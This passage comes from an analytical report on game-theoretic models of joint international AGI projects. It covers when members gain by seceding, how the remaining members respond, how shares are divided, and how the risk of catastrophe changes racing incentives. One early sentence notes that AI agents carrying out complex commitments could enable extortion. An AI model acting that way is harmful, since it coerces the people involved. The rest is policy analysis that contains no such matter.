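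The losers might also keep some power to retaliate. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a leader that tries to keep a laggard out of a technology race. Regular payments fail because the laggard foresees that the leader will stop paying once its lead is too large for the laggard to compete, so the laggard refuses the deal. A single advance payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

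Sharing technology can work where payments fail, because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats. That threat no longer deters cheating once someone has won. When the prize for finishing first is large, sharing works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) warns that shared technology could also tempt a laggard into a race it would otherwise have skipped. In the exit condition, sharing moves the strength ratio a towards 1.

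A technical device might be able to enforce a promise after that point. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments and legal contracts among the existing tools for making commitments binding, and proposes versions for AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that AI agents could carry out commitments with complex conditions, but warns that this ability could also enable extortion and make mistakes irreversible. The divided model weights and kill switches in Forethought's 2026 plan are devices of this kind. They make a promise more convincing than a signature does, provided that the winner couldn't train a replacement model.

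These replies work best when the winner still needs something from the others, such as chips, trade or peace. But then the losers have some leverage, so L, the payoff from losing, was probably not that low. If the winner needs nothing from anyone, the gap between winning and losing is widest, and the winner has the least reason to keep its promise to share. So an analyst shouldn't assume both that losing would be very bad and that a sharing agreement would certainly hold.

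A simple way to account for doubt is to multiply the promised transfer by the probability that the winner will pay. In the running example with equal rivals and r = 1, a promised transfer of 20 raises the value of leaving by 10 if payment is certain and by 5 if the probability of payment is 50%.

The same doubt applies to the joint project, because its fixed share is also a promise. The member whose territory holds most of the data centers may be able to break it. If there is a one in four chance that this member will keep everything, a share of 40 is worth only 30, the same as an equal rival can expect from leaving.

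## How the remaining members respond, and which shares keep a member in

The calculations so far treated the remaining members as one rival with one budget. After a departure, they might instead start separate programs or keep a joint program that each hopes the others will pay for. A state that would lose to a united rival could do well against a disorganized one, so an analyst has to predict the response before calculating u, the net contest payoff.

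### Three responses to a departure

Suppose three equally capable states share a project worth 1, and each holds a third of it. Winning a race alone is also worth 1, losing is worth 0, and decisiveness, r, is 1.

If the project collapses after one state leaves, all three race separately. By the earlier formula for equal contestants, each spends 2/9 for a one-third chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 1/9.

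If the other two stay together and coordinate, they choose a single budget that maximizes their combined payoff. If together they are twice as strong as the leaver, the strength ratio, a, is 1/2, and the leaver has a one-third chance of winning. Because r is 1, the leaver's net payoff is the square of that chance, again 1/9.

This second result depends on the two states' strengths adding up. If they only pool their money, and a unit of effort costs them as much as it costs the leaver, they are no stronger than one state. The leaver then has an even chance of winning and a net payoff of 1/4. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch 2010) includes a formula that gives the same value for this case. Strengths are more likely to add up when each country has a limited supply of cheap electricity and good researchers, because a program that draws on two countries can grow further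 before its costs rise.

The last possibility is that the other two stay together but free-ride. Each decides for itself how much to contribute, and they split the prize equally if they win. Let the leaver spend X and the other two spend Y in total.

- An extra dollar from the leaver raises its chance of winning by Y/(X + Y)², and it would keep the whole prize. It therefore stops where Y/(X + Y)² = 1.
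- An extra dollar from one of the others raises their joint chance by X/(X + Y)², but that state would get only half the prize. It stops where X/(X + Y)² = 2.

So X is twice Y, and solving the two equations gives X = 2/9 and Y = 1/9. The leaver wins with probability 2/3, and its expected payoff after subtracting X is 2/3 − 2/9 = 4/9.

| What the other two do | Leaver's chance of winning | Leaver's payoff | Payoff to each of the others |
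|---|---|---|---|
| Race separately | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Stay together and coordinate | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Stay together but free-ride | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1/9 |

Staying is worth 1/3, so a state should leave only if it expects the others to free-ride. The gap between a leaver's payoff when the others free-ride and its payoff when the group collapses grows with the size of the project. *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests* (Sánchez-Pagés, 2007) shows that with n equal members, a leaver nets 1/n² if the group collapses and ((n − 1)/n)² if the remaining members stay together and free-ride. With nine members, those payoffs are 0.01 and 0.79.

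The remaining members do best by coordinating, which earns them twice as much as either alternative. A state considering leaving should expect them to try to coordinate. Their success probably depends on the treaty's rules on contributions. A share that is fixed whatever happens gives a member no reward for paying more than the minimum, so a treaty that fixes shares should also fix contributions.

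Another remedy is to reward contributions directly. Bloch describes a rule, proposed by the economist Shmuel Nitzan, that divides part of a group's prize equally and the rest according to what each member contributed. If the group divides the whole prize by contribution, each member spends what it would spend alone, and the leaver again gets 1/9. Forethought's 2026 plan, which divides profits according to investment, has some of this effect.

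### When secession pays

In *When does universal peace prevail?*, Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran (2006) studied when one member gains by leaving an agreement that includes everyone. In their main model, identical contestants form groups, and a group's chance of winning is its share of total effort. The winning group divides a fixed prize equally. Members choose their efforts either independently, which leads to free-riding, or jointly.

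Effort x costs x²/2 in this model, so each unit costs more than the last. For a state acting alone, this is a Tullock contest with r = 1/2. A state that spends z gets effort √(2z), and the √2 cancels when its effort and its rival's go into the formula for winning:

**p = √z / (√z + √z′),**

where z′ is the rival's spending. As a check, the formula for equal rivals, u = (2 − r)/4, gives 3/8 at r = 1/2. Bloch and colleagues find the same payoff for a lone state facing one other.

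A coordinated group also gains by dividing the work. Each member's first units of effort use the fewest resources, so k members get √k times as much effort from a given budget as one state would. At r = 1/2, this is equivalent to being k times as strong, so the members' strengths add up, as in the coordinated case above.

The next table gives the leaver's payoff in this model, as a fraction of the prize.

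| Members before the departure | Share from staying | Others race separately | Others coordinate | Others free-ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.375 |

A member that leaves always loses if the others split up too. If the others stay together but free-ride on one another, the leaver always gains when the project had at least three members. If they stay together and coordinate, it gains only when the project had at least five.

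These results differ from those for r = 1 in two ways. When r is 1, a free-riding group gets weaker as it grows, because each member would receive a smaller part of the prize and has less reason to contribute. When r is 1/2, the first units of effort barely reduce a member's payoff, so every member contributes a little. The group's total effort always equals the leaver's, and the leaver has an even chance of winning however many states it faces. A coordinated group is less of a deterrent at r = 1/2, because its greater strength improves its odds less, so a state that leaves two others nets 0.29, compared with 0.11 at r = 1.

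### Would the others really split up?

Bloch and colleagues also let the members choose their response. One member proposes a group, which forms if everyone in it agrees. Someone outside the group then makes the next proposal, and this continues until every member belongs to a group or stands alone. They analyze only the case in which group members free-ride.

Once any group has formed, everyone left over prefers to race alone. If one state leaves a three-member project, the other two would get 0.219 each by staying together and 0.222 each by separating. The first state foresees this and expects 0.22 from leaving and 0.33 from staying. It therefore proposes the full coalition, which is the only equilibrium.

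The difference between 0.219 and 0.222 is too small to rely on. If the two remaining states saved even a little money by sharing a data center, they would stay together, and the first state would gain by leaving. Sánchez-Pagés found that at r = 1 the remaining members are indifferent between staying together and separating, and the game can end with one state racing against all the others.

Coordination among the remaining members makes a split even less likely. By Bloch and colleagues' formula, two remaining states get 0.23 each if they coordinate, more than the 0.22 they get if they separate. (The table in their 2002 working paper gives 0.21 for coordinating, which would imply the opposite, but this looks like a misprint.) In a three-member project, the first state should still stay, because it would net only 0.29 against a coordinated pair. In a five-member project, it should leave even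 though the other four would stay together, where they get 0.14 each instead of 0.12.

Friction inside the project can make it more believable that the remaining members would split up if one left. Sánchez-Pagés considers groups that get less total value from the prize the larger they are, perhaps because the members quarrel over it. In one example, the prize is worth 100 to a lone winner, and five members who share it peacefully get 9 each. If one state left and the other four stayed together, the leaver would net 79 and the others would get 1.1 each. But the four would separate, because they could then get 4 each, and the leaver would also end up with 4. Since that is less than 9, every member stays. If the friction is severe enough, though, no group forms.

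Other economists have asked whether two states would join forces against a third. In a 1998 model by Skaperdas, three contestants have fixed strengths, and allies who win must then compete with each other for the prize. Garfinkel (2004), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, reports that two of them form a stable alliance only if their efforts count for more combined than they do separately. In Garfinkel's formula, this means raising each side's total effort to a power above 1. That power plays the same role as r, so the alliance is stable only in a fairly decisive race.

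Esteban and Sákovics (2003) reached the more pessimistic conclusion that no alliance forms in their three-player model, which lets players choose their efforts. Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, explain that allies hold back because winning is worth less to them when they will have to fight each other over the prize, and because each hopes the other will make the effort needed to win.

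Members of a joint AGI project with agreed shares avoid fighting over the prize, provided the agreement survives a state's departure. If the departing state had enforced the agreement, the remaining members may expect to fight over the prize.

Konishi and Pan show that alliances can form when members contribute different things that work best together, such as chips from one country and researchers from another. This complementarity has to be moderate. If the contributions are too easy to substitute for each other, members leave to race alone. If they are too complementary, everyone joins one alliance, and its members then fight each other over the prize. In between, two alliances of similar size can form, and everyone does better than if each state raced alone.

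The project might therefore break into blocs instead of single states. Garfinkel also finds that when there are enough contestants, alliances of similar size can be stable because free-riding within them reduces the resources used in the conflict between them. A state that left and faced two or three blocs would get a payoff between those in the tables above.

### When members disagree about how to use AGI

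A state may leave because it dislikes what the project plans to do, even if its share of the money is generous. Bloch and colleagues have a second model for this, in which the members' preferred policies are evenly spaced along a line from 0 to 1. Each member loses the distance between its preferred policy and the one the winner adopts. A winning group adopts the midpoint of its members' positions, so a project that includes everyone adopts 1/2.

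With three members, a state at one end of the line loses 0.50 by staying. If it leaves, its total loss, including what it spends on the contest, is:

- 0.59 if the other two separate
- 0.55 if they stay together and coordinate
- 0.495 if they stay together and free-ride

The state gains only in the last case, and only slightly. Bloch and colleagues prove that a state at the end of the line never gains by leaving a group that coordinates, however many members there are. One reason is that leaving moves the remaining group's policy further from what the state wants. For example, a government that wants to deploy AGI much later than its partners do would lose its moderating influence on them if it left.

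This model and the one with a prize consider only one departure at a time, and neither allows side payments. Bloch and colleagues were dissatisfied with how stable the full coalition turned out to be, since groups often fight in practice. They suggested that explaining such conflict would probably require other factors, such as ethnic or group identity.

### Cutting the leaver off from shared technology

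The remaining members can also make the leaver's own program more expensive. *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests* (Dollinger, 2024) separates two kinds of cooperation that a joint AGI project would combine. Members of an alliance pool their efforts and share the prize. Members of a technological partnership lower each other's costs, so each state in a partnership of t states bears only 1/t of the cost of its own effort. If a state's exit from the alliance harms its technological partners, they can expel it from the partnership too.

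When cost rises with the square of effort, the threat of losing access to the technology keeps every member in, however many there are. With three equal members, the model's equations give a leaver 0.375 of the prize if it keeps access and 0.22 if it doesn't. Staying is worth 0.33, so a member gains by leaving only if it keeps access. The version published in 2026 concludes that the threat of exclusion is enough to stabilize the full alliance unless free-riding is extreme.

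Free-riding is extreme when each unit of effort costs the same, which corresponds to r = 1. An excluded leaver then nets 1/4 of the prize, however many members remain. A larger group has better technology, but each of its members would get a smaller part of the prize, and the two effects cancel. Exclusion therefore deters a leaver from a three-member project, where staying is worth 1/3. In a four-member project, it cuts the leaver's payoff from 0.56 to 0.25, exactly what staying is worth, so the leaver is indifferent. With five or more members, exclusion fails. (Dollinger's working paper says that it fails with three or more, but that proof gives the square of one half as one half.)

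Threats like this often fail because carrying them out would hurt the states that made them, but Dollinger shows that in the version with constant costs, the remaining members never lose by excluding the leaver.

The model assumes that partners can take the technology back from a state that leaves. That state would lose access to the project's chips and later research, but its scientists would remember what they had learned. Exclusion should therefore work best early in a project, or when progress depends on a continuing supply of hardware. Forethought's plan relies partly on this dependence on supply, because a member that left to race would lose its AI-related trade with the others.

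### A project with unequal members

Real projects would have members of very different strengths. Suppose four states hold 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 of a project's total capabilities, and that capabilities add up when states work together. The project is worth 1 (J = 1), winning alone is also worth 1, and losing is worth 0. If one member leaves, the others keep working together.

The largest member is then 1.5 times as strong as the other three combined (0.6/0.4). The two-sided payoff formulas give the following values of leaving. The last two rows compare these values with two ways of dividing the project.

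| | Member with 0.6 | Member with 0.2 | Each member with 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving at r = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Leaving at r = 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Leaving at r = 2 or more | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Staying with equal shares | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Staying with proportional shares | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The largest member would leave if shares were equal. Its payoff from leaving is lowest when r is a little above 1.5, but even then it is 0.30, more than the equal share of 0.25. The smaller members would accept equal shares, which give them more than they could get by racing.

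Proportional shares keep the largest member in at every value of r in the table. At r = 1 they keep every member in, as they would in any project with these payoffs. If a state with a fraction c of the capabilities leaves, it has a chance c of winning against the rest and nets c², which is always less than its proportional share, c.

At r = 0.5, however, all three smaller members gain by leaving a proportional split. Luck matters so much that a small program's chance of winning is much higher than its share of the capabilities. The member with 0.2 of the capabilities wins a third of the time, and the members with 0.1 win a quarter of the time. Any member with less than a quarter of the capabilities would gain by leaving, which matches Bloch and colleagues' result that a coordinated group fails to deter one of five equal members from leaving. In this example, the smallest members gain when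 r is below about 0.63, and the member with 0.2 gains when r is below about 0.55.

A compromise on shares can still keep all four members in the project at r = 0.5. Their payoffs from leaving add up to 0.96, just under the project's total value of 1, so every member can get more by staying. Shares of 0.44, 0.23, 0.165 and 0.165 would achieve this. When r is below about 0.48, the payoffs from leaving add up to more than 1, and no fixed shares can keep every member in.

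The project also has to survive departures by groups. At r = 0.5, the three smaller members could net 0.33 by leaving together, which is less than the 0.40 they hold under a proportional split. As a group they do better by staying, even though each would gain by leaving alone. Equal shares do worse. At r = 1, the two largest members hold 0.50 but would net 0.64 by leaving together.

### What if the smaller members cannot stay united?

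The prospect that the remaining group will collapse deters a state from leaving if it is no stronger than the others, but may encourage a dominant one to leave. Suppose r = 1 and the three smaller members race separately after the largest leaves. The two smallest would spend nothing, because they could not expect to recover their costs. The largest would then face one active rival a third as strong, so it would win 75% of the time and net 0.56, compared with 0.36 against a united group.

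If the three stay together but free-ride, the largest member does better still. Suppose they would divide the prize in proportion to their capabilities, so the member with 0.2 would get half. Only that member has enough at stake to make any effort. It has a third of the largest member's strength and half as much to win, so the largest member's effective strength ratio is 6. The largest member wins six times in seven and nets 0.73, which is more than its proportional share of 0.60.

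In an all-pay auction, a collapse is enough to make the largest member leave. Its only active rival would again have a third of its strength, so it would net 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. At r = 0.5, a collapse makes leaving less attractive. Small programs have a real chance in such a race, so the largest member does worse against several separate rivals than against one united rival, netting 0.36 instead of 0.43.

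For a state this dominant, a treaty that keeps the others working together can therefore matter more than a modestly larger share. Under the 2026 Intelsat plan, eight founders would have to coordinate if the US withdrew, and an analyst should ask whether they could agree on budgets and a site quickly enough to matter.

### When the members would spend the money anyway

If the spending is sunk, each state compares its share with its chance of winning, and J is also measured before that spending is subtracted. The table shows each state's chance of winning against a united group.

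| Decisiveness (r) | Member with 0.6 | Member with 0.2 | Each member with 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

At r = 1, proportional shares leave every member indifferent between staying and leaving. Above 1, the largest member gains by leaving, so a proportional split gives the small members too much in a decisive race. At r = 2, the largest member would need more than 0.69 of the project to stay. The others should be willing to agree to this, because the payoffs each would get by leaving alone add up to only about 0.08.

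Below r = 1, the small members are the ones who leave. At r = 0.5, the four chances add up to 1.38, so no division of a project worth 1 would keep every member.

### What a joint surplus changes

A joint project may be worth more to its members combined than a solo victory would be to the winner. It could avoid duplicated research, for example, or make other countries more willing to buy its products. If J rises to 1.2 and nothing else changes, equal shares are worth 0.30 each, and proportional shares are worth 0.72, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.12.

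| Case | Who gains by leaving if J = 1 | Who gains by leaving if J = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, any r from 0.5 up | Largest member | Largest member |
| Proportional shares, r = 0.5 | The three smaller members | The two smallest members |
| Proportional shares, r of 1 or more | Nobody | Nobody |
| Proportional shares, r = 1, others free-ride | Largest member | Largest member, by about 0.01 |
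| Proportional shares, all-pay auction, others race separately | Largest member | Nobody |
| Proportional shares, spending sunk, r = 1.5 or 2 | Largest member | Nobody |

The other members stay united and coordinate unless the table shows otherwise. When spending is sunk, a surplus of this size keeps the largest member in the project until r reaches about 2.3. In the first example, with three equal members and r = 1, the surplus raises each share to 0.40, still less than the 0.44 a state could net by leaving and competing against two free-riders.

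With equal shares, the project needs a much larger surplus to keep the largest member in. J would have to be at least 1.71 at r = 0.5, 1.44 at r = 1 or 1.33 at r = 2. Changing the shares alone can often keep every member in. At r = 1, no member gains by leaving a project worth 1 if the largest member gets more than 0.36, the next more than 0.04 and the smallest members more than 0.01 each.

That leaves a wide range for bargaining, but the members' capabilities may change after they sign. Suppose the largest member has a fixed share of 0.60 in a project worth J = 1. It gains by leaving once it has more than 77% of the total capabilities at r = 1, or 71% at r = 2. If J is 1.2, these thresholds rise to 85% and 78%. A treaty could allow for this by giving the member most likely to pull ahead a larger share at the start, or by tying later shares to measured capabilities. Tying shares to capabilities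 would give members a reason to build up their own programs, which the joint project is supposed to make unnecessary.

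## Adding a catastrophe that would hit every state

So far, the only downsides of racing in these models have been the money spent and the chance of losing. A race could also end in a disaster that hits every state, such as humans losing control of an AI system.

Let q₀ be the probability of catastrophe while the joint project is intact, and q₁ the probability once a member has left to race. Let C be what a catastrophe would cost the state, measured from the same zero as the other payoffs. A state that stays collects its share only if there is no catastrophe, so staying is worth (1 − q₀)·s·J − q₀·C. (If the project's own costs are large, the analyst should subtract them separately, because members pay them even if the project ends in disaster.)

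The winner of a race also collects its prize only if there is no catastrophe. Both rivals therefore treat the prize spread as (1 − q₁)·D and cut their budgets in proportion. As long as the budgets themselves don't affect the risk, u stays the same, and leaving is worth (1 − q₁)·(L + D·u) − q₁·C. The state should leave when

**(1 − q₁)·(L + D·u) − (1 − q₀)·s·J > (q₁ − q₀)·C.**

The cost of catastrophe counts only in proportion to q₁ − q₀, the risk that leaving adds.

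In the running example with r = 1, a state with twice its rival's strength gets 45.5 by leaving and 40 by staying. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% with the project intact and 15% in a race. Leaving is then worth 38.7 and staying 38 before counting C, the state's loss in a catastrophe, so the state should stay if C is more than about 7. For a state with four times its rival's strength, the threshold is about 140, or one and a half times the winner's payoff.

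These examples treat q₁ as fixed. In a real race, it would depend on how many precautions the rivals skipped, which would in turn depend on decisiveness and the prize spread.

### Why decisive races are usually more dangerous

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that have fixed research capabilities and each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers a state's performance by one unit. The logistic formula, with decisiveness m, converts the gap in performance into each state's chance of winning. The winner deploys the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

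A safe win is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a safe loss 1 − η. The modelers call η "enmity", and it is the prize spread on this scale.

The model has a simple solution when the states know they are equal. Let z be the safety level that both choose. A little more safety makes a state's own deployment more likely to work, which is worth 1/2 per unit because the state deploys half the time. It also lowers the state's chance of winning by m/4 per unit, and winning is worth η·z more than losing. The two effects balance when

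**z = 2/(m·η),**

or at full safety if this is above 1. The table gives the probability of disaster, with each state's expected payoff in brackets.

| Decisiveness (m) | η = 1 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% (0.50) | 0% (0.75) | 0% (0.88) |
| 4 | 50% (0.25) | 0% (0.75) | 0% (0.88) |
| 8 | 75% (0.13) | 50% (0.38) | 0% (0.88) |
| 16 | 88% (0.06) | 75% (0.19) | 50% (0.44) |

At m = 4, a state that dropped all its safety work would multiply its odds of winning by about 55.

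The danger depends on the product of decisiveness and the prize spread, so doubling either one has the same effect, and halving the prize spread cancels out a doubling of decisiveness.

A narrower prize spread also makes leaving more tempting, and the risk of disaster strengthens this effect. Suppose a perfectly safe joint project gives each of two equal states 0.5. At m = 4 and η = 1, a race is worth 0.25 to each, so both should stay. If the loser's payoff rises from 0 to 0.5, η falls to 0.5 and the race becomes completely safe. The race is then worth 0.75 to each state, so both should leave.

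The general result depends on what the states know. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that if each state knows only its own capability, or neither state's, risk always rises with decisiveness unless risk is zero. If both capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one decided almost entirely by luck. In their simulations of this case, risk rises sharply with m at first, then falls slightly once m is above 20.

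The exception is a race with a clear leader. If one state is known to be 0.5 ahead and η = 1, the model's equations give a probability of disaster of about 40% at m = 4 and 60% at m = 16, but 50% when the better performance always wins. In that case the leader can use part of its lead for safety and still be certain of winning.

Members of a joint project would know a lot about each other's programs, so the public-information case probably best describes a departure. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. In the model's main example, public information makes the race safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

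They also consider a race in which both states run risky tests, which seems likely after a departure. Each state then benefits less from its own caution. If neither state knows its capability and η is 0.9, both choose 45% less safety when both states' tests matter equally than when only the winner's tests matter.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this made the race more decisive and more dangerous. An analyst who uses a value of m from early in the race could therefore underestimate q₁.

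In this model the states don't choose their budgets, so it describes the danger of a race without its financial cost.

### When the threat of catastrophe stops a state from racing

In the race-or-pause model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses causes no catastrophe and can still win, but is slower. A safe win is worth 1, so C is measured in safe wins, and the "winner's advantage" is the prize spread on the same scale. The model uses the logistic form, with uncertainty σ in place of decisiveness m, and doubling σ has the same effect on the odds as halving m.

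For two equal states, their formulas give the following thresholds. A state should race only if C is below the number shown.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Winner's advantage | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. It also creates a 12% risk of catastrophe (15% of 82%). The two effects balance when a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

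If the rival is already racing, pausing cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%. The risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12%, because the rival will probably win and take the same risk. A state would pause only if C were above 8.9.

When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Doubling the uncertainty lowers both thresholds and narrows the range between them, because a state that pauses is then more likely to win anyway.

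The weaker state has more reason to race. Suppose the stronger one has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, with σ at 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1. Once C exceeds about 1.4, the stronger state should pause regardless of what the weaker one does. If the stronger state pauses, the weaker one should race until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. In the earlier contests, the cost of racing deterred weak states, but racing costs no money here.

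The 15% is the modelers' reading of surveys, in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. With a risk of 5%, the thresholds in the first row would be 2.9 and 5.2. (Racing also gives a smaller speed advantage in that case, because the model ties speed to risk.)

This model describes a moratorium rather than a joint project, because two states that both pause still have separate programs and one of them still wins. An analyst can adapt it to a joint project by replacing the payoff from mutual pausing with a fixed share. For two equal states with a share worth 0.5, the threshold for leaving is again 1.6 if the other state continues carefully. If the other state responds by racing, leaving is worth 0.425 − 0.15·C, which is always less than the share, even before the leaver pays for its program.

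### How much of the danger comes from the contest

In the model of three racing companies described earlier, Gan compares racing with following a common rule that limits every company's research so as to maximize their combined payoff.

| | Race | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for capability research | 50% | 0.06% |
| Time from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best experts | 18 months | 69 months |
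| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model produces the figures for the common rule.

Companies race for two reasons. Arriving earlier improves their odds of winning, and each company counts only a third of the danger it creates because the other two bear the rest. If speed no longer affected who won, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. But if each company first had to count all of the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the advantage of speed after that would close the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the advantage of speed closes 65% of the gap.

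When Gan starts from a 25% risk of catastrophe in a race, the contest explains 69% of the gap if it is counted first, 20% if it is counted second, and 44% on average. The contest therefore matters less when the technology is less dangerous.

In this model too, decisiveness is multiplied by the size of the prize, so halving decisiveness slows the companies as much as halving the prize did in the earlier example, and the risk drops to 49%. If the contest is twice as decisive, companies put all the computing power they can into research and the risk is 81%.

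The players in Gan's model are companies competing for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe costs them only their future earnings. A government would also count the harm to its citizens, but it might care more about losing than a company would. Gan set the contest's decisiveness so that companies spend half their computing power on research, so the large role of the contest partly reflects that assumption.

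The number of programs also matters. Gan's model gives a 53% risk with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models companies, which divide limited resources between speed and safety. In its model, splitting an industry into more companies shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number, companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

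If a departure would break a joint project into several programs, an analyst should use a higher q₁ than for a two-sided race. In an earlier example with equal members and r = 1, the leaver did at least as well when the project collapsed as when the remaining members responded together. The added risk of catastrophe could make collapse the worse outcome for the leaver.

### Would the others race in response?

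A high risk of catastrophe may also discourage the remaining members from racing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. In the main example, each country values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at 4, and they would share control equally if both paused or both raced. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. After subtracting development costs, a country gets:

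- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 if it advances and the other country never responds
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other country advances

A country that broke the agreement openly would start a race and reduce its own payoff from 2.5 to 1.0. It could gain by breaking out secretly, but a 32% chance of being detected in time is enough to deter it.

This deterrent works because the other country prefers racing to waiting. If the risk with both racing were above about 53%, and nothing else changed, the other country would do better to wait. The country that broke the agreement could then expect to keep its 3.2.

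The same problem appears when Gan uses the risks from the full model of AI development, where a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring would deter one. Its threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause.

A higher estimate of the danger doesn't always favor staying in a joint project. It makes a race less attractive, but a state that leaves first may not have to race. An analyst who raises q₁ should check again whether the other members would respond to a departure.

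### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a model in which the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether states race. Two rivals are able to deploy AGI worth V. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. The first to deploy gets a fraction 1 − S of the value, the second gets S, and a catastrophe costs each of them C. Their expected payoffs are:

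- First: (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·C − I
- Second: S·π·V − (1 − π)·C

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever

**V > I / ((1 − 2S)·π),**

and C does not appear in this condition.

Suppose π = 0.8, I = 10, S = 0, C = 100 and V = 30. The first state to deploy expects −6 and the second −20. Each would therefore rather go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed. This happens for any V between 12.5 and 37.5, a range the paper calls the "suicide region". If C doubles, the top of the range rises to 62.5 and the bottom stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which states deploy AGI at an expected loss.

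Sharing the prize can close this range. The second state's share has to be at least

**S\* = (1 − π)·C / (I + 2·(1 − π)·C).**

In the example, S\* is 0.4. At that value, neither state gains by going first until V reaches 62.5, also the point at which deployment benefits the two states as a group. As C grows, S\* approaches one half, so a very dangerous technology requires an almost equal split. Like a windfall clause, the split works only if the states believe the winner will pay.

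The disagreement with Roussel and colleagues is about whether one state's restraint lowers the probability of catastrophe. In the preemption model it doesn't, because the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, so q₁ = q₀ in the exit condition. C then drops out, and the chance of survival cancels because it multiplies both remaining terms. The state should therefore leave exactly when L + D·u > s·J.

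Roussel and colleagues' model gives the same result in an extreme case. When a rival is racing, pausing reduces the risk only because the careful state might still win. That chance shrinks towards zero as uncertainty does, so the value of C needed to justify pausing grows without limit. Their much lower threshold of 1.6 applies when the rival has not started racing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), restraint also reduces the danger. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent restraint by both firms is not. At intermediate levels, either can be an equilibrium. When the hazard is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, so a large enough hazard does stop the race in this model.

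In Gan's model of three companies, one company's restraint has an effect between these extremes. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes this difference when comparing its model with that of Abraham and colleagues. In the latter, states decide whether to cooperate before a race begins, and cooperation can last if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of going first. The preemption model starts once the race is under way.

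How much the risk of catastrophe should deter a member from leaving a joint project depends on who is already racing. If the project includes every state that could build AGI soon, there is no race until someone leaves. Leaving then adds a lot of risk, so C should weigh heavily in the decision. But if China were racing against a US-led project, much of the danger would exist whether or not a smaller member left. If that member's departure raised the risk from 14% to 15%, only a hundredth of C would count against leaving.

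The catastrophe term can even favor leaving if a state believes its own program would be safer than the project's. In the preemption model, if a state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, the benefit of going first rises by a tenth of C.

Suppose a member thinks the joint project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and its own program would have a 10% chance. If it left and had an even chance of winning, the overall risk would be 15%. In the running example with equal rivals and r = 1, leaving would be worth 25.5 − 0.15·C and staying 32 − 0.2·C, so the state should leave if C is above 130. But this assumes that neither program becomes less careful once they are competing. If the race raised the overall risk to 20%, C would no longer affect the choice and the state should stay.

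## Putting numbers on decisiveness and prize spread

The examples so far assumed values for decisiveness, r, and the prize spread, D. Researchers can estimate r for contests that happen often, such as elections, battles and basketball games. A race to AGI would probably happen only once, so an analyst has to rely on indirect evidence and check how much the advice depends on that evidence.

### Estimating decisiveness from many contests

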